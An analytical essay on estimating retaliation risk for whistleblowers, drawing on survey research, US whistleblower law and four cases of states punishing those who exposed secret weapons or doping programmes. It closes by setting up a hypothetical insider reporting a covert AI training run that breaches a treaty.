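The contracts officer's estimate of about one in two accounts for the people she would accuse, what they approved and whom she would tell, but not for her own position. She may have supportive managers, a senior grade, a way to stay anonymous or legal protection from retaliation. According to the research, her managers' support and whether anyone finds out that she made the report matter more than her grade or the law.

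### The 2005 meta-analysis

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis that combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in all. It examined what correlates with the intention to report wrongdoing, with actual reporting, and with retaliation. It concluded that retaliation "might best be predicted using contextual variables", which describe the whistleblower's surroundings rather than the whistleblower.

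Researchers who pool correlations usually give larger samples more weight. Suppose three studies with 100, 300 and 4,000 participants find correlations between managers' support and retaliation of −0.40, −0.30 and −0.10, respectively. The simple average is −0.27, but the weighted average is only −0.12, because the largest study has nine tenths of the participants. If that study covered an unusual workforce or used a poor question, the pooled figure would have the same problem.

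The 26 samples in the meta-analysis covered three outcomes and many possible predictors, so the pooled figure for any one predictor of retaliation probably comes from only a few samples. The 1980 federal survey alone had 8,592 respondents, nearly half as many as the whole meta-analysis. The correlations also overlap, since each sample supplied about seven of them on average. An adviser can take a general direction from this work, but shouldn't treat any single coefficient as settled.

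Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that personal traits, context and the type of wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people intended to report it than to whether they actually did. Studies that ask people whether they would report, such as the experiments that Batolas and colleagues combined, may therefore exaggerate how much each feature matters in practice.

Context could also look like a better predictor than traits partly because retaliation affects how whistleblowers answer questions. It can change how much support they think they had, but not their memory of their age or pay.

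Edirisinghe and colleagues did not pool the results of the studies they reviewed. The nearest later meta-analysis, *Experienced Incivility in the Workplace*, covers rude or disrespectful treatment at work, whether or not the target had reported wrongdoing. It found that context was more strongly associated with such treatment than either personality or demographic characteristics (including rank and length of service). That agrees with the whistleblowing result, but one of its two measures of context was how uncivil employees thought their workplace was, and people who experience incivility will naturally rate their workplace as more uncivil.

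### Support from supervisors and managers

Near and Miceli used the 1980 federal survey to test predictors of retaliation in a 1986 article. Their method, hierarchical regression, adds predictors in stages to show whether each new group improves the prediction. According to Edirisinghe and colleagues, whistleblowers suffered more kinds of retaliation when their supervisors and top managers were hostile, and when the wrongdoing was serious. In a 1989 article that added the 1983 survey, Near and Miceli also linked retaliation to hostile co-workers.

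These two articles use the same 1980 data, so they aren't independent confirmations. But two studies of employees who had complained of sex discrimination also found more retaliation where top management was hostile. On the US military base, lack of support was the only cause of retaliation that Rehg and colleagues found significant for both men and women. Lack of support has held up as a predictor across more surveys than any other.

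A supervisor's hostility is hard to tell apart from retaliation. A whistleblower whose manager gives her a vindictive appraisal will report both a reprisal and an unsupportive manager on the same questionnaire.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 people report wrongdoing, 60 of them suffer retaliation, and their managers' earlier support had no effect on who suffered it. When a researcher asks about that support afterwards, 90% of the 60 victims and 40% of the other 140 describe their managers as unsupportive.

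| What the whistleblower says afterwards | Suffered retaliation | Did not | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers were unsupportive | 54 | 56 | 49% |
| Managers were supportive | 6 | 84 | 7% |

The survey would find a sevenfold difference in risk even though support had protected nobody. The actual figures probably reflect both this error and some real protection. In Brown and Smith's study, co-workers seldom retaliated without managers, so a manager who refuses to take part probably removes much of the danger.

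Before the client reports, an adviser should therefore look for concrete evidence of her supervisor's support, such as how he treated the last person who raised a problem and whether he will put his backing in writing. General warmth is weaker evidence, because he may not have considered the risks of defending her. If he answers to the person she accuses, he can decline to punish her himself but may be unable to stop an order from above.

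Findings on support from outside the organization conflict. Parmerlee and colleagues found more retaliation against whistleblowers whose cases lacked public support. The Korean study of external whistleblowers found that help from government or campaigning groups had no detectable effect on bullying by colleagues. Both results may be right, because an employer may hesitate to dismiss a popular whistleblower for fear of harming its reputation, a concern that resentful colleagues don't share.

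### Does seniority protect the reporter?

If the dependence theory is right, a senior employee should be safer than a junior one because she is harder to replace. Some evidence supports this. Low power was associated with retaliation among men on the military base, though not among women. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes research by David Mayer and others in which speaking up helped leaders and staying silent about ethical lapses counted against them. People may see objecting as part of a leader's job but as presumptuous in anyone else. However, people's opinion of an objector is a poor guide to how a chief executive will treat someone who accuses them.

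Parmerlee and colleagues, by contrast, found that organizations retaliated more against people they valued for their age, experience or education. According to Edirisinghe and colleagues, the study drew on cases from 1971 to 1977, and its respondents included a university professor, nurses, supermarket cashiers, a bridge painter and a doughnut baker. The Civil Rights Act forbade retaliation, so all of them could file a second complaint if it occurred, but this protection did not prevent it.

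A selection effect could explain part of this. Everyone in the study had filed an official complaint of discrimination. An employer that wants to keep a valued employee has good reason to settle her grievance before she files, which would keep her out of the sample. The valued employees who did file may be mostly those whose employers had already decided to fight. If so, the study describes what happens to a senior person after negotiation fails and is weak evidence of her risk of retaliation when she first raises a grievance.

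Senior employees, like older ones, may also know of more serious wrongdoing. If rank reduces the risk from any given report but leads people to report riskier matters, the two effects can cancel out in a survey. That would fit the many null results. The 1989 analysis of federal employees found no clear effect of pay or length of service, and Skivenes and Trygstad found none for length of service in Norway.

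When managers report wrongdoing, their superiors may want them gone quickly, because managers work close to the leaders they accuse and can hardly go on carrying out a policy they have denounced. In the study of callers to the British advice line, employers were more likely to dismiss senior people.

In 2018, Kenny and Fotaki surveyed 92 whistleblowers who were no longer in their posts because of their reports, for *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*. Most were professionals or skilled workers, followed by managers and executives. Because everyone in the sample had already left their post, and they were recruited largely through advocacy groups, the survey can't show that managers are more likely than clerks to lose their jobs. But it does show that holding a senior post doesn't guarantee that a whistleblower will keep it.

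The same survey is more useful for estimating how much losing a job costs. Two thirds of the respondents who gave details had lost earnings, and those people were worse off by an average of £483,654 since reporting, or about £58,000 a year. A well-paid client has more salary to lose and may find fewer equivalent jobs. Her adviser should therefore consider her rank when estimating how much dismissal would harm her, although the evidence doesn't justify adjusting the chance of dismissal for rank.

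Researchers also need to distinguish having the power to report from being safe when reporting. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's suggestion that older and more senior employees are more likely to have "the commitment and power to employ voice". This may explain why these employees report, but it doesn't mean that they suffer less harm.

### Anonymity

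To punish someone for a report, a person must know or suspect that she made it. Anonymity may therefore protect a reporter more than anything else she can control, but there is little direct evidence on how well it works. Edirisinghe and colleagues note that researchers on the aftermath of whistleblowing have paid less attention to anonymity because it shields people from the organization's response.

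An anonymous reporter withholds her name even from the recipient of the report, while a confidential reporter gives her name to the recipient, who promises to keep it private. Confidential reporting lets an investigator ask her questions, but the recipient might reveal her name by accident. Anonymity does not prevent distress over the wrongdoing itself, or mistreatment by a boss who was already hostile for other reasons.

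Either arrangement can fail if few people could have known what the report reveals. Suppose four people had access to the contract files, and the division head has no reason to suspect one more than another. He will think there is a 25% chance that the contracts officer made the report. If he remembers that she objected to one of the awards, and considers her five times as likely as each of the others to have reported it, the chance rises to 5 in 8, or 63%. If 40 people had access, it would rise to only 11%, even with the same objection.

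An adviser therefore needs to find out how many people had the information and whether the client has already complained about it. Details in the report can narrow the group of possible sources. A date may point to a meeting that three people attended, and a copied document may carry marks that show who printed it. Leaving out a detail that the investigator could find independently can sometimes widen the group again.

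A division head who needs to be certain may do nothing to an employee even if he is 63% sure that she made the report. A vindictive one may punish the most likely suspect when he is only 11% sure, and he may pick the wrong person. A client who reports anonymously should consider whether a colleague is likely to take the blame. Anonymity also has a legal drawback, because a manager who punishes the client on suspicion can say that he never knew who made the report, and she may struggle to prove otherwise.

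The starting rate of 36% covers only identified reporters, so the adviser can adjust it directly. If the contracts officer's risk is 50% once her name is known, and the adviser puts the chance of it coming out at 60%, her overall risk is about 30%, plus some risk of reprisals based on suspicion alone. The 60% is a judgement, but it needs as much care as any other number in the forecast, because halving it would lower her risk more than any plausible change in her grade would.

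### Whether legal protection reduces reprisals

Laws against retaliation could deter managers who fear losing a case. Congress banned reprisals against federal whistleblowers in 1978. The Whistleblower Protection Act strengthened the ban in 1989 and let employees take their own cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board when the office responsible for protecting them declined to do so. *Can Laws Protect Whistle-Blowers?* (Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan, 1999), the most direct test of deterrence, compared employees' answers in the federal surveys of 1980 and 1983, before the Act, with those in the 1992 survey.

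Bishara, Callahan and Dworkin (2013), in *The Mouth of Truth*, summarize the results.

| | 1980 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses who reported the wrongdoing | 30% | 51% |
| Whistleblowers whose identity was known | 74% | 55% |
| Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation | 17% | 38% |

The figures differ slightly from the Board's own, but both show that retaliation did not become rarer after the stronger law.

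A rough calculation suggests that the rise in retaliation between 1980 and 1992 cannot be explained entirely by the law encouraging vulnerable people to report, as one defence of it holds. If the retaliation rates cover only identified reporters, as the Board's do, then about 22 of every 100 witnesses reported openly in 1980, and 4 of them suffered retaliation. In 1992, about 28 reported openly and 11 suffered retaliation. Even if all six additional reporters had suffered retaliation, they would not account for all seven additional victims.

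The people who switched to anonymous reporting were presumably those with the most to fear, so their switch should have lowered the rate of retaliation among those who still reported openly. The explanation could still hold if the people who reported openly in 1992 differed greatly from those who did so in 1980. But it seems more likely that employees became readier to recognize retaliation and call it that, that the wrongs they reported had changed, or that managers retaliated more.

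None of this proves that the law backfired. It applied to nearly all federal employees at once, so the researchers had no similar group for comparison, and retaliation might have risen further without the law. The law may also have contributed to the shift toward subtler reprisals that the Board described. But later figures show no delayed benefit. Edirisinghe and colleagues report that 37% of identified whistleblowers on the military base suffered retaliation in 1997, although military rules may have protected them better than other federal employees. The federal rate in 2010 was 36%.

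Evidence on state laws is thinner. Bishara and colleagues found no evidence that these laws had reduced reprisals, and cite two studies in which the earliest ones had no effect on the number of lawsuits over retaliation. Lawsuits are a poor measure of reprisals, because a law that halved the number of reprisals and doubled the share of victims who sued would leave the number of lawsuits unchanged. Gaps in coverage could also explain a weak effect. Every state has some form of protection, and most offer general protection to public employees, but fewer than half offer it to private employees.

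Al-Thani and Wright (2026), in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, reviewed research published since 2000 and concluded that whistleblowers in organizations with weak cultures remain vulnerable despite legal reform. They chose studies for their relevance and combined them in a narrative, so their review can't show how much culture matters. But it suggests that a law's effect depends on the people who apply it. A manager has more reason to obey the law if he expects his superiors to enforce it than if he expects them to pay for his lawyer.

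An adviser shouldn't lower the estimate of a client's overall risk merely because a law protects the client. The federal starting rates come from employees who already had legal protection, so subtracting something for the law would count it twice. A lack of protection is a better reason to adjust the estimate, at least for dismissal. Many private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them for any reason unless an exception applies, so the dismissal rate from the federal surveys is probably too low for them.

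### Ranking the predictors

The order below reflects both how much each predictor seems to matter and how good the evidence is. No study has compared all of them, so the order is a judgement.

| Rank | Predictor | Apparent effect | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employer knows or can guess who reported | Very large | Strong in logic, with little direct measurement |
| 2 | Supervisors and managers are hostile or unsupportive | Probably large | Consistent across several surveys, but whistleblowers described support after the event |
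| 3 | The wrongdoer outranks the reporter or controls her job | Moderate; odds of career harm 1.7 to 1.8 times as high | Fairly good, though the best figures concern sexual assault in the military |
| 4 | The wrongdoing is serious | Probably moderate | Several surveys, with no significant effect among men on the military base |
| 5 | The organization depends on the wrongdoing | Raises risk by an unknown amount | One direct test, with about 39 cases of retaliation |
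| 6 | Leaders approved the wrongdoing | Probably raises risk by an unknown amount | Mostly reasoning |
| 7 | Co-workers are hostile | Matters mainly for informal reprisals | Hard to separate from managers' hostility |
| 8 | The report went outside the organization | Clear correlation, uncertain added risk | Weak on cause, because retaliation often came first |
| 9 | The reporter is a woman | Higher perceived retaliation on the military base | Too few comparable studies |
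| 10 | The reporter has low rank | Inconsistent | Studies conflict |
| 11 | The reporter's age, education, pay or length of service | Small or inconsistent | Several studies, many with null results |
| 12 | The law protects the reporter | No demonstrated reduction in the overall rate | Comparisons over time without a control group |

A predictor can rank low because the evidence is poor, not because its effect is weak. Approval from superiors ranks sixth because nobody has measured it well, and better research might move it near the top. Age, education, pay and length of service rank eleventh because researchers have tested them several times and found few consistent effects.

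The first two predictors deserve most of an adviser's time, but both overlap with the predictors below. A division head who approved the contracts is also likely to be a hostile manager, and the contracts officer's estimated risk of 50% already allows for that. If her branch chief promises in writing to support her, and has defended a whistleblower before, her adviser might lower the estimate to a little over 40%. The reduction should be small because the branch chief works for the man she is accusing.

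## When the state is the wrongdoer

The contracts officer can take her evidence to an inspector general outside the division head's control, and if the division head punishes her, she can complain to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An insider who exposes a secret government programme may have nobody in the country to turn to. The wrongdoer is about as powerful as a wrongdoer can be, the wrong is systemic and usually approved from above, and the people willing to act on a report are often abroad. The predictors of retaliation that relate to the wrongdoer, the wrong and the reporting channel are therefore all at or near their highest.

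The workforce surveys leave out most people who expose wrongdoing by a state, so an adviser has to rely on individual cases. The four below concern German rearmament, Israel's nuclear weapons, Russian nerve agents and Russian doping. They show how governments have retaliated, but not how often.

### What a government can do that an employer cannot

A government can change the law to punish a whistleblower, whereas an employer has to act within the law, or at least appear to. Russian security officers arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in October 1992 for revealing a nerve agent programme, although the official list of state secrets did not then include chemical weapons. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin added them by an order on 30 March 1993, and prosecutors used it against Mirzayanov. The order was marked "Top Secret", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls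 Closed Trial 'a Crime'* (1994), and Mirzayanov obtained it only while preparing his defence.

A government also runs the police and the prisons, and it can close a courtroom to the public. It can stop a whistleblower from leaving the country or send agents after one who has left. It can retaliate against the recipient of the disclosure too, which an employer can seldom do to a newspaper or a regulator.

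When a state prosecutes a whistleblower's report as treason or a breach of secrecy, the court asks whether the defendant was loyal or kept an oath, and may hardly consider whether the programme was lawful. The charge also discredits the whistleblower, as the defamation stage does in O'Day's account, but with a court's authority behind it.

Some prosecutions of this kind are defensible. *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (Moynihan, 1994) placed in the US Senate's record an article by the writer David Wise, who defended Mirzayanov but accepted that every country may protect its military secrets. A formula for a nerve agent would help other people make it, whether or not the original programme was lawful, so it matters what the reporter disclosed. A post on Mirzayanov's own blog, *NYT Holiday Books Edition Features Author Vil S. Mirzayanov's 'State Secrets'* (2014), maintains that he never gave away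 formulas or methods of synthesis.

When a government charges someone with revealing a secret, it tends to confirm that the secret is real. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, made this argument when he urged Russia to drop the case. A government may therefore prefer a closed trial, a quiet dismissal or no response at all, if it thinks few people will believe the report.

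### Germany's secret air force

On 12 March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist who wrote under a pseudonym. The article described two military flying units, one disguised as a coastal department of Lufthansa and the other as a test section for the aircraft maker Albatros. Each had 30 to 40 aircraft, and some of these were occasionally abroad.

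The Treaty of Versailles, in force since 1920, forbade Germany to keep any military or naval air force (Article 198), so this is the clearest breach of the four. The army and navy commands ran the units. According to the article, the defence minister's staff had moved and renamed one unit so that he would not have to explain it if a member of parliament asked about it again.

In November 1931 Germany's supreme court, the Reichsgericht, sentenced both men to 18 months in prison under a 1914 espionage law. It held the trial behind closed doors and refused to hear any of the defence's 19 witnesses. Its successor for criminal cases, the BGH (1992), summarized the reasoning when Ossietzky's daughter asked for a retrial. The 1931 judges accepted that the units were military units in disguise and that the article was therefore true in substance. But they held that nobody had a right to publicly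 denounce the country's breaches of international law. In their view, a citizen owed the country loyalty and could seek compliance only through the domestic authorities.

A member of parliament had already tried that, and the ministry had prepared to evade the next question. Domestic law did forbid some of the conduct. The daughter's lawyers pointed to 1926 regulations that made building military aircraft punishable by a fine or up to three months in prison. The two men were sentenced to 18 months, six times the maximum prison term for building the aircraft they had exposed.

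The BGH refused the retrial because German law does not allow a case to be reopened for a mistake of law, however bad. It was also not enough that foreign governments had known about the rearmament in general, because the daughter would have had to prove that they knew the exact facts on which the conviction rested.

Kreiser fled to France after the verdict and never served his sentence. Ossietzky stayed, went to prison in May 1932 and was released after 227 days under a Christmas amnesty. The Nazis arrested him again in February 1933, and he died in 1938 from the effects of Gestapo detention. Since he had opposed the Nazis for years, this second imprisonment can't simply be counted as retaliation for the article. It does show that a change of government can leave a reporter far worse off than the original sentence did.

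Neither man neatly fits the usual definition of a whistleblower. Kreiser knew the aviation industry but was not clearly a member of the organization he exposed, and Ossietzky was his editor. The case is better evidence of how a state treats disclosure and the people who publish it than of how it treats its own staff.

### Israel's nuclear weapons

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Hall (2026) tells his story in *40 years later*, written for a physicians' organization that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The centre laid him off in early 1985, but his trade union helped him get the job back. He then secretly photographed the site, resigned that October, and in September 1986 gave the photographs to *The Sunday Times* in London. His information suggested there was enough material for up to 150 nuclear weapons.

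Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret nuclear programme that Vanunu exposed did not breach it. This makes his case a useful comparison with the others, in which the disclosures revealed breaches. If governments punish disclosure mainly because it reveals a breach, Vanunu should have fared better than the others, but he fared worse than all of them except Ossietzky.

Two nuclear experts needed weeks to check Vanunu's information. Before *The Sunday Times* could publish it, an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, posed as an American tourist and lured him from Britain to Rome, where agents drugged and abducted him on 30 September. The newspaper already had his material and still ran the story on 5 October, while he was on a cargo ship bound for Israel. Because the story had not yet appeared when the agents approached him, he had no public attention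 to protect him.

After a secret trial, an Israeli court convicted Mordechai Vanunu of treason, espionage and collecting information to harm state security, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the full sentence, including 11 years in solitary confinement. An Israeli member of parliament said the security services, not a court, had ordered the isolation.

The punishment continued after his release in 2004. The authorities barred him from leaving Israel, speaking to foreigners without permission, or going within 500 metres of an airport or border crossing. He went back to prison for three months in 2010 for contact with foreigners. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to lift the restrictions because it found that he would probably publish what he knew, although his knowledge was more than 30 years old. He wrote in July 2024 that the state had renewed the restrictions for another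 year. Hall plainly sympathizes with him, but the facts about his sentence and the terms of his release don't depend on her view of what he did.

### Soviet and Russian nerve agents

Mirzayanov worked at a secret institute in Moscow that developed chemical weapons, and once headed its counterintelligence department. He objected through the institute's usual channels without success. In 1991 he hinted at the programme in a Moscow newspaper, but few people besides his employer and the KGB noticed. The institute dismissed him in February 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero* (1992) reports that this happened during a round of staff cuts. The cuts gave the institute an innocent explanation for dismissing him.

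In September 1992 Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, described the programme in *Moscow News*. They wrote that the institute had produced a nerve agent, later known as Novichok, more potent than any known before. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October. He had already been dismissed before this decisive external report, and the arrest that followed it was a much harsher reprisal.

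When Mirzayanov spoke out in September 1992, no treaty in force forbade Russia to develop a nerve agent. The Soviet Union and the United States had agreed in 1990 to stop large-scale production of chemical weapons. Neither country had ratified that agreement, though President Boris Yeltsin had said in January 1992 that Russia would observe it. Negotiators had only just settled the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans development. Russia signed it in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. Signatories have a general duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose even before it takes effect, so Russia was under a stronger obligation when it tried Mirzayanov than when he spoke out.

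Accounts of the case differ on whether the research broke an international agreement. The Independent reported that it broke promises by Gorbachev and Yeltsin but no international agreement, much as a Russian Foreign Ministry official had argued. The Iofe Center's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich* says that Mirzayanov accused Russia's leaders of violating a convention that nobody had yet signed. Waller (2016), an advocate for the scientists whose account in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* stops in December 1993, refers to a 1989 accord that required each side to list the chemical agents it was developing. If Waller describes the accord accurately, hiding the agent may have violated it even though developing the agent did not.

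It is also uncertain how far up the approval went. Gorbachev gave the weapon's creators a Lenin Prize in 1991, but a former staff member said that the generals had based their application on an older agent and that Gorbachev may not have known about the new one. Fyodorov was convinced that the generals hid it from Yeltsin too. Chernomyrdin's order shows that the government backed the prosecution, whatever it had known about the programme.

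Mirzayanov spent 11 days in Lefortovo prison and was released after reform-minded legislators intervened. He remained under restrictions during a 15-month investigation and faced up to eight years in prison. When the closed trial began in January 1994, he refused to take part and went back to jail until 22 February. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 March.

### Russian state doping

Grigory Rodchenkov directed Moscow's anti-doping laboratory from 2006. In November 2015 a commission of the World Anti-Doping Agency found that he was central to a cover-up of positive drug tests and had destroyed 1,417 urine samples. He had to resign that month and soon left for the United States with help from Bryan Fogel, who was making the documentary *Icarus*. In 2016 he told *The New York Times* that he had mixed three banned drugs with liquor for dozens of athletes at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi.

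Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency, found in 2016 that Russia's sports ministry had directed a doping scheme with help from the security service, the FSB. Russia had ratified UNESCO's convention against doping in sport, which came into force in 2007 and requires governments to act against doping in line with the principles of the World Anti-Doping Code. A government that organizes doping plainly acts against the convention, but the penalties that followed, such as bans from the Olympics, came through the Code, which binds the sports bodies that sign it rather than states.

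Russian investigators opened a case against Rodchenkov for abuse of office, and in 2017 a Moscow court ordered his arrest in his absence. This charge is harder to identify as retaliation than a charge of revealing secrets, because he had admitted serious misconduct. Insiders who know a secret programme well have often helped to run it, so a government can punish them for their part in it. One test is how the government treats the people who gave the orders. Vitaly Mutko, who was sports minister during the Sochi games and denied any state scheme, became a deputy prime minister in October 2016.

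### The cases compared

| | Ossietzky and Kreiser | Vanunu | Mirzayanov | Rodchenkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation in force | Treaty of Versailles, Article 198 | None under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No treaty ban on development; unratified accord and leaders' promises on production | UNESCO convention; the Code bound sports bodies only |
| Who ordered the programme | Army and navy commands | Israeli state | Chemical weapons generals; approval by Gorbachev and Yeltsin uncertain | Sports ministry, with the FSB's help |
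| Recipient | German weekly | British newspaper | Russian and American newspapers | American filmmaker and newspaper; anti-doping investigators |
| Charge | Betraying military secrets | Treason, espionage and collecting secret information | Revealing state secrets | Abuse of office |
| Punishment | 18-month sentences, of which Ossietzky served 227 days | Abduction, 18 years in prison, restrictions ever since | Dismissal, two periods in jail, 15-month investigation | Arrest order and exile |
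| What limited it | Flight for Kreiser; amnesty for Ossietzky | Almost nothing | Foreign pressure, a weak legal case and sympathetic legislators | Refuge in the United States |

The predictors are high in every column, so they can't explain why the time served in prison ranges from none to 18 years. The legal obligation does vary, but the severity of the punishment doesn't vary with it. The man whose country had broken no treaty served the longest sentence, and critics of the clearest breach received no leniency. It seems to matter more whether the state could get hold of the person and whether it needed something from foreigners who cared about the case.

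### Why Mirzayanov went free

The formal reason for ending the case was that his actions did not amount to a crime. According to the Iofe Center, the acting prosecutor general, Ilyushenko, signed the decision. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona credits Yuri Kazannik, an earlier prosecutor general, but also says that Kazannik left office in January, two months before the case ended.

The prosecution's legal case was weak. Russia's new constitution forbade prosecution under unpublished laws, and the order on chemical weapons was secret and retroactive. But the defence had made these arguments in January, the three judges had rejected every motion, and the law had not changed by March.

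The US State Department had asked several times for international observers at the trial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*, and American diplomats protested again just before President Clinton visited Moscow in January. Wise thought Western pressure was a large part of the reason for the outcome. So did Will Englund, the *Baltimore Sun* reporter whom investigators had questioned about his interview with Mirzayanov. He recalls that the government was desperate for an excuse to stop. It found one when Andrei Mironov, a human rights activist who had signed the record of Englund's questioning, said the record was inaccurate.

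Both writers were close to the campaign and may overrate its effect. The pressure also did not work quickly. Clinton came and signed accords that included American money for destroying Russian chemical weapons, and Mirzayanov was back in jail within weeks. Most plausibly, the pressure gave the government a reason to stop prosecuting him, and the flaws in the case let it do so without conceding that he had been right to speak.

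The dependence theory would predict this if it applied to governments. Russia was asking the United States for hundreds of millions of dollars to destroy its chemical stocks, and could not easily get the money elsewhere. Germany depended on other countries for a good result at the coming disarmament conference in Geneva. Its foreign ministry feared that a trial would amount to a confession and helped to delay it for well over a year, but the defence ministry eventually got the trial it wanted. Dependence on other countries can thus slow or weaken a prosecution, but officials who don't bear the diplomatic consequences may press on.

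Mirzayanov never obtained lasting compensation. A Moscow court ordered the prosecutors and his former institute to pay him 30 million rubles, about $15,500 (The Moscow Times, *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*), but a court later overturned the award (The Moscow Times, *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*). His institute also sued him after the criminal case ended, according to Times Higher Education.

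His release is a poor guide to what would happen in Russia today. The Moscow Times (2025) reported lawyers' estimate that nearly 80% of treason cases in modern Russia began after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A defence lawyer quoted in Global Voices' *Russian photographer gets a draconian sentence for sending open source materials abroad* (2025) said that many of these cases rest on public information that officials later declared secret. That method embarrassed prosecutors in 1994 but has apparently become routine, and Western governments can now withhold far less that Moscow wants.

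### What exile prevented

Kreiser and Rodchenkov avoided prison by reaching a country that would not hand them over. In exile, they were also free to speak. While Ossietzky waited to begin his sentence, a Paris newspaper used information from Kreiser to publish an account of the closed trial.

Vanunu was abroad too, but no government had taken responsibility for his safety. He was in London as a newspaper's source, and an agent could persuade him to travel to a third country. A host state's willingness to shelter them protected the other two more than distance did. A travel ban later led Vanunu to seek asylum in Norway, Sweden and Ireland. They turned him down because he had to apply from inside the country, which the ban prevented him from doing.

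Even a country willing to shelter a whistleblower cannot guarantee their safety. Freedom House, an American research organization, recorded at least 854 physical incidents between 2014 and 2022 in which governments pursued people abroad. Few of those people were whistleblowers, so the count does not measure how often whistleblowers are targeted. Some governments have also used Interpol notices to have exiles detained and deported.

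Exile protects a whistleblower, but it is also a reprisal when the person leaves only to escape punishment. Rodchenkov stayed free, but he had to leave his country and has lived in hiding. A forecast that counts only arrests would wrongly class his case as one without retaliation.

### Whether relatives were reached

The families suffered in all four cases, although no court appears to have convicted a relative. Mirzayanov's wife, Nuria, came home from taking their four-year-old to kindergarten and found about 15 men hammering on the door. The authorities did not let her see her husband in Lefortovo, and the family of four had to live on small grants from human rights groups. Vanunu married a Norwegian professor in 2015 and applied to join her in Norway, but Israel's courts kept the travel ban in place.

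Rodchenkov's wife and children stayed in Russia when he left. Officials could punish them for his disclosures, but it is much less clear whether they have. A government that can't reach a whistleblower in exile may still be able to reach the family. The threat can work even if officials never act on it, since an insider may keep quiet out of fear for relatives.

An adviser should distinguish harm aimed at relatives from harm they suffer because the whistleblower is punished. A family that depends on one salary will suffer from a dismissal or an arrest even if nobody intends it to. Sending relatives abroad before the report may protect them from deliberate reprisal, but it won't replace the lost income, and their departure may expose the whistleblower.

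### What four famous cases can show

The state pursued criminal charges in all four cases, but four cases are too few to show that prosecution is close to certain, even if they had been drawn at random. If governments prosecuted only 47% of such people, four random cases would all involve prosecution about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). These cases are also far from random. They are famous in large part because of a trial or an abduction, as are the intelligence cases among Beri and Baker's 30.

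Two groups are missing from the data. People who told a foreign government or a journalist without anyone finding out may have suffered no retaliation, so leaving them out makes disclosure look more dangerous than it is. Leaving out people whom the state silenced before they could report makes it look less dangerous.

Andrei Zheleznyakov nearly belonged to the silenced group. If he had died a year earlier, people outside the programme might never have heard of him. Waller recounts that a leak poisoned him in 1987 while he was testing a Novichok agent. The KGB told his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage and made them sign a pledge of confidentiality. He received a disability pension on condition that he kept quiet, and did so for five years. He spoke out in late 1992 in support of Mirzayanov and Fyodorov, and died the following July.

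Waller's account also allows a comparison of several people who spoke about the same programme at about the same time, which the famous cases do not. Vladimir Uglev, a designer of the weapons, lost his job and came under criminal investigation. Vladimir Petrenko, a former officer who said that the army had exposed him to a chemical agent, lost his post and his pension after he won a council seat and criticized the programme. Both men had immunity from prosecution as elected councillors, and leaders of Petrenko's old laboratory campaigned to have his immunity removed. Fyodorov, who had co-signed the article that led to Mirzayanov's arrest, spent only a short time in detention. Of these four and Zheleznyakov, only Mirzayanov is known to have spent more than a brief period in custody.

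Security officers also questioned Englund for hours and demanded notes and documents from two Moscow publications. Waller was looking for persecuted scientists, so he probably missed anyone who spoke out without consequences. Still, his cases suggest that dismissal, investigation and loss of a pension may be more common than long imprisonment, even when the wrongdoer is a state.

The cases are most useful as evidence of what is possible. A government may act before publication, as Israel did, or jail someone twice during a 15-month investigation without securing a conviction, as Russia did. It may also keep punishing a person long after the secret has lost its military value. An adviser can treat dismissal as close to the worst outcome for an ordinary employee, but it may be only the first reprisal against someone who exposes a state. The forecast then needs separate estimates for arrest,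 prosecution, a ban on leaving the country and harm to the family.

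## Estimating the risk for an insider who reports a state's breach of an AI treaty

As of December 2026, no treaty in force appears to both limit AI development and provide for verification, so an insider who reports a government's breach of one is still hypothetical. But researchers have drafted such treaties, and their plans for exposing secret projects rely partly on insiders, who will want to know what would happen to them if they came forward.

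Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published one of these drafts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and research that brings such AI closer. An international technical body, the verifier, would coordinate checks on whether the parties comply. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

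Suppose a similar treaty is in force, and an engineer's company is secretly training a model larger than the treaty allows. Her government, a party to the treaty, ordered the project and classified it. The company has given the verifier a false account of what its chips are doing. The engineer works in a team of 12, has signed a secrecy undertaking, and has a husband and a young son. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists covert state projects like this one first among the threats that motivate the paper.

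The engineer could report the project to her company's management, to the domestic regulator that enforces the treaty or to the verifier.

### What differs from an ordinary workplace

The contracts officer could lose her job for telling the truth to the wrong person, while the engineer could go to prison for it under secrecy laws, even if the project is illegal. The engineer's government can also quietly withdraw her security clearance, which ends her work on the project without anyone having to dismiss her for reporting.

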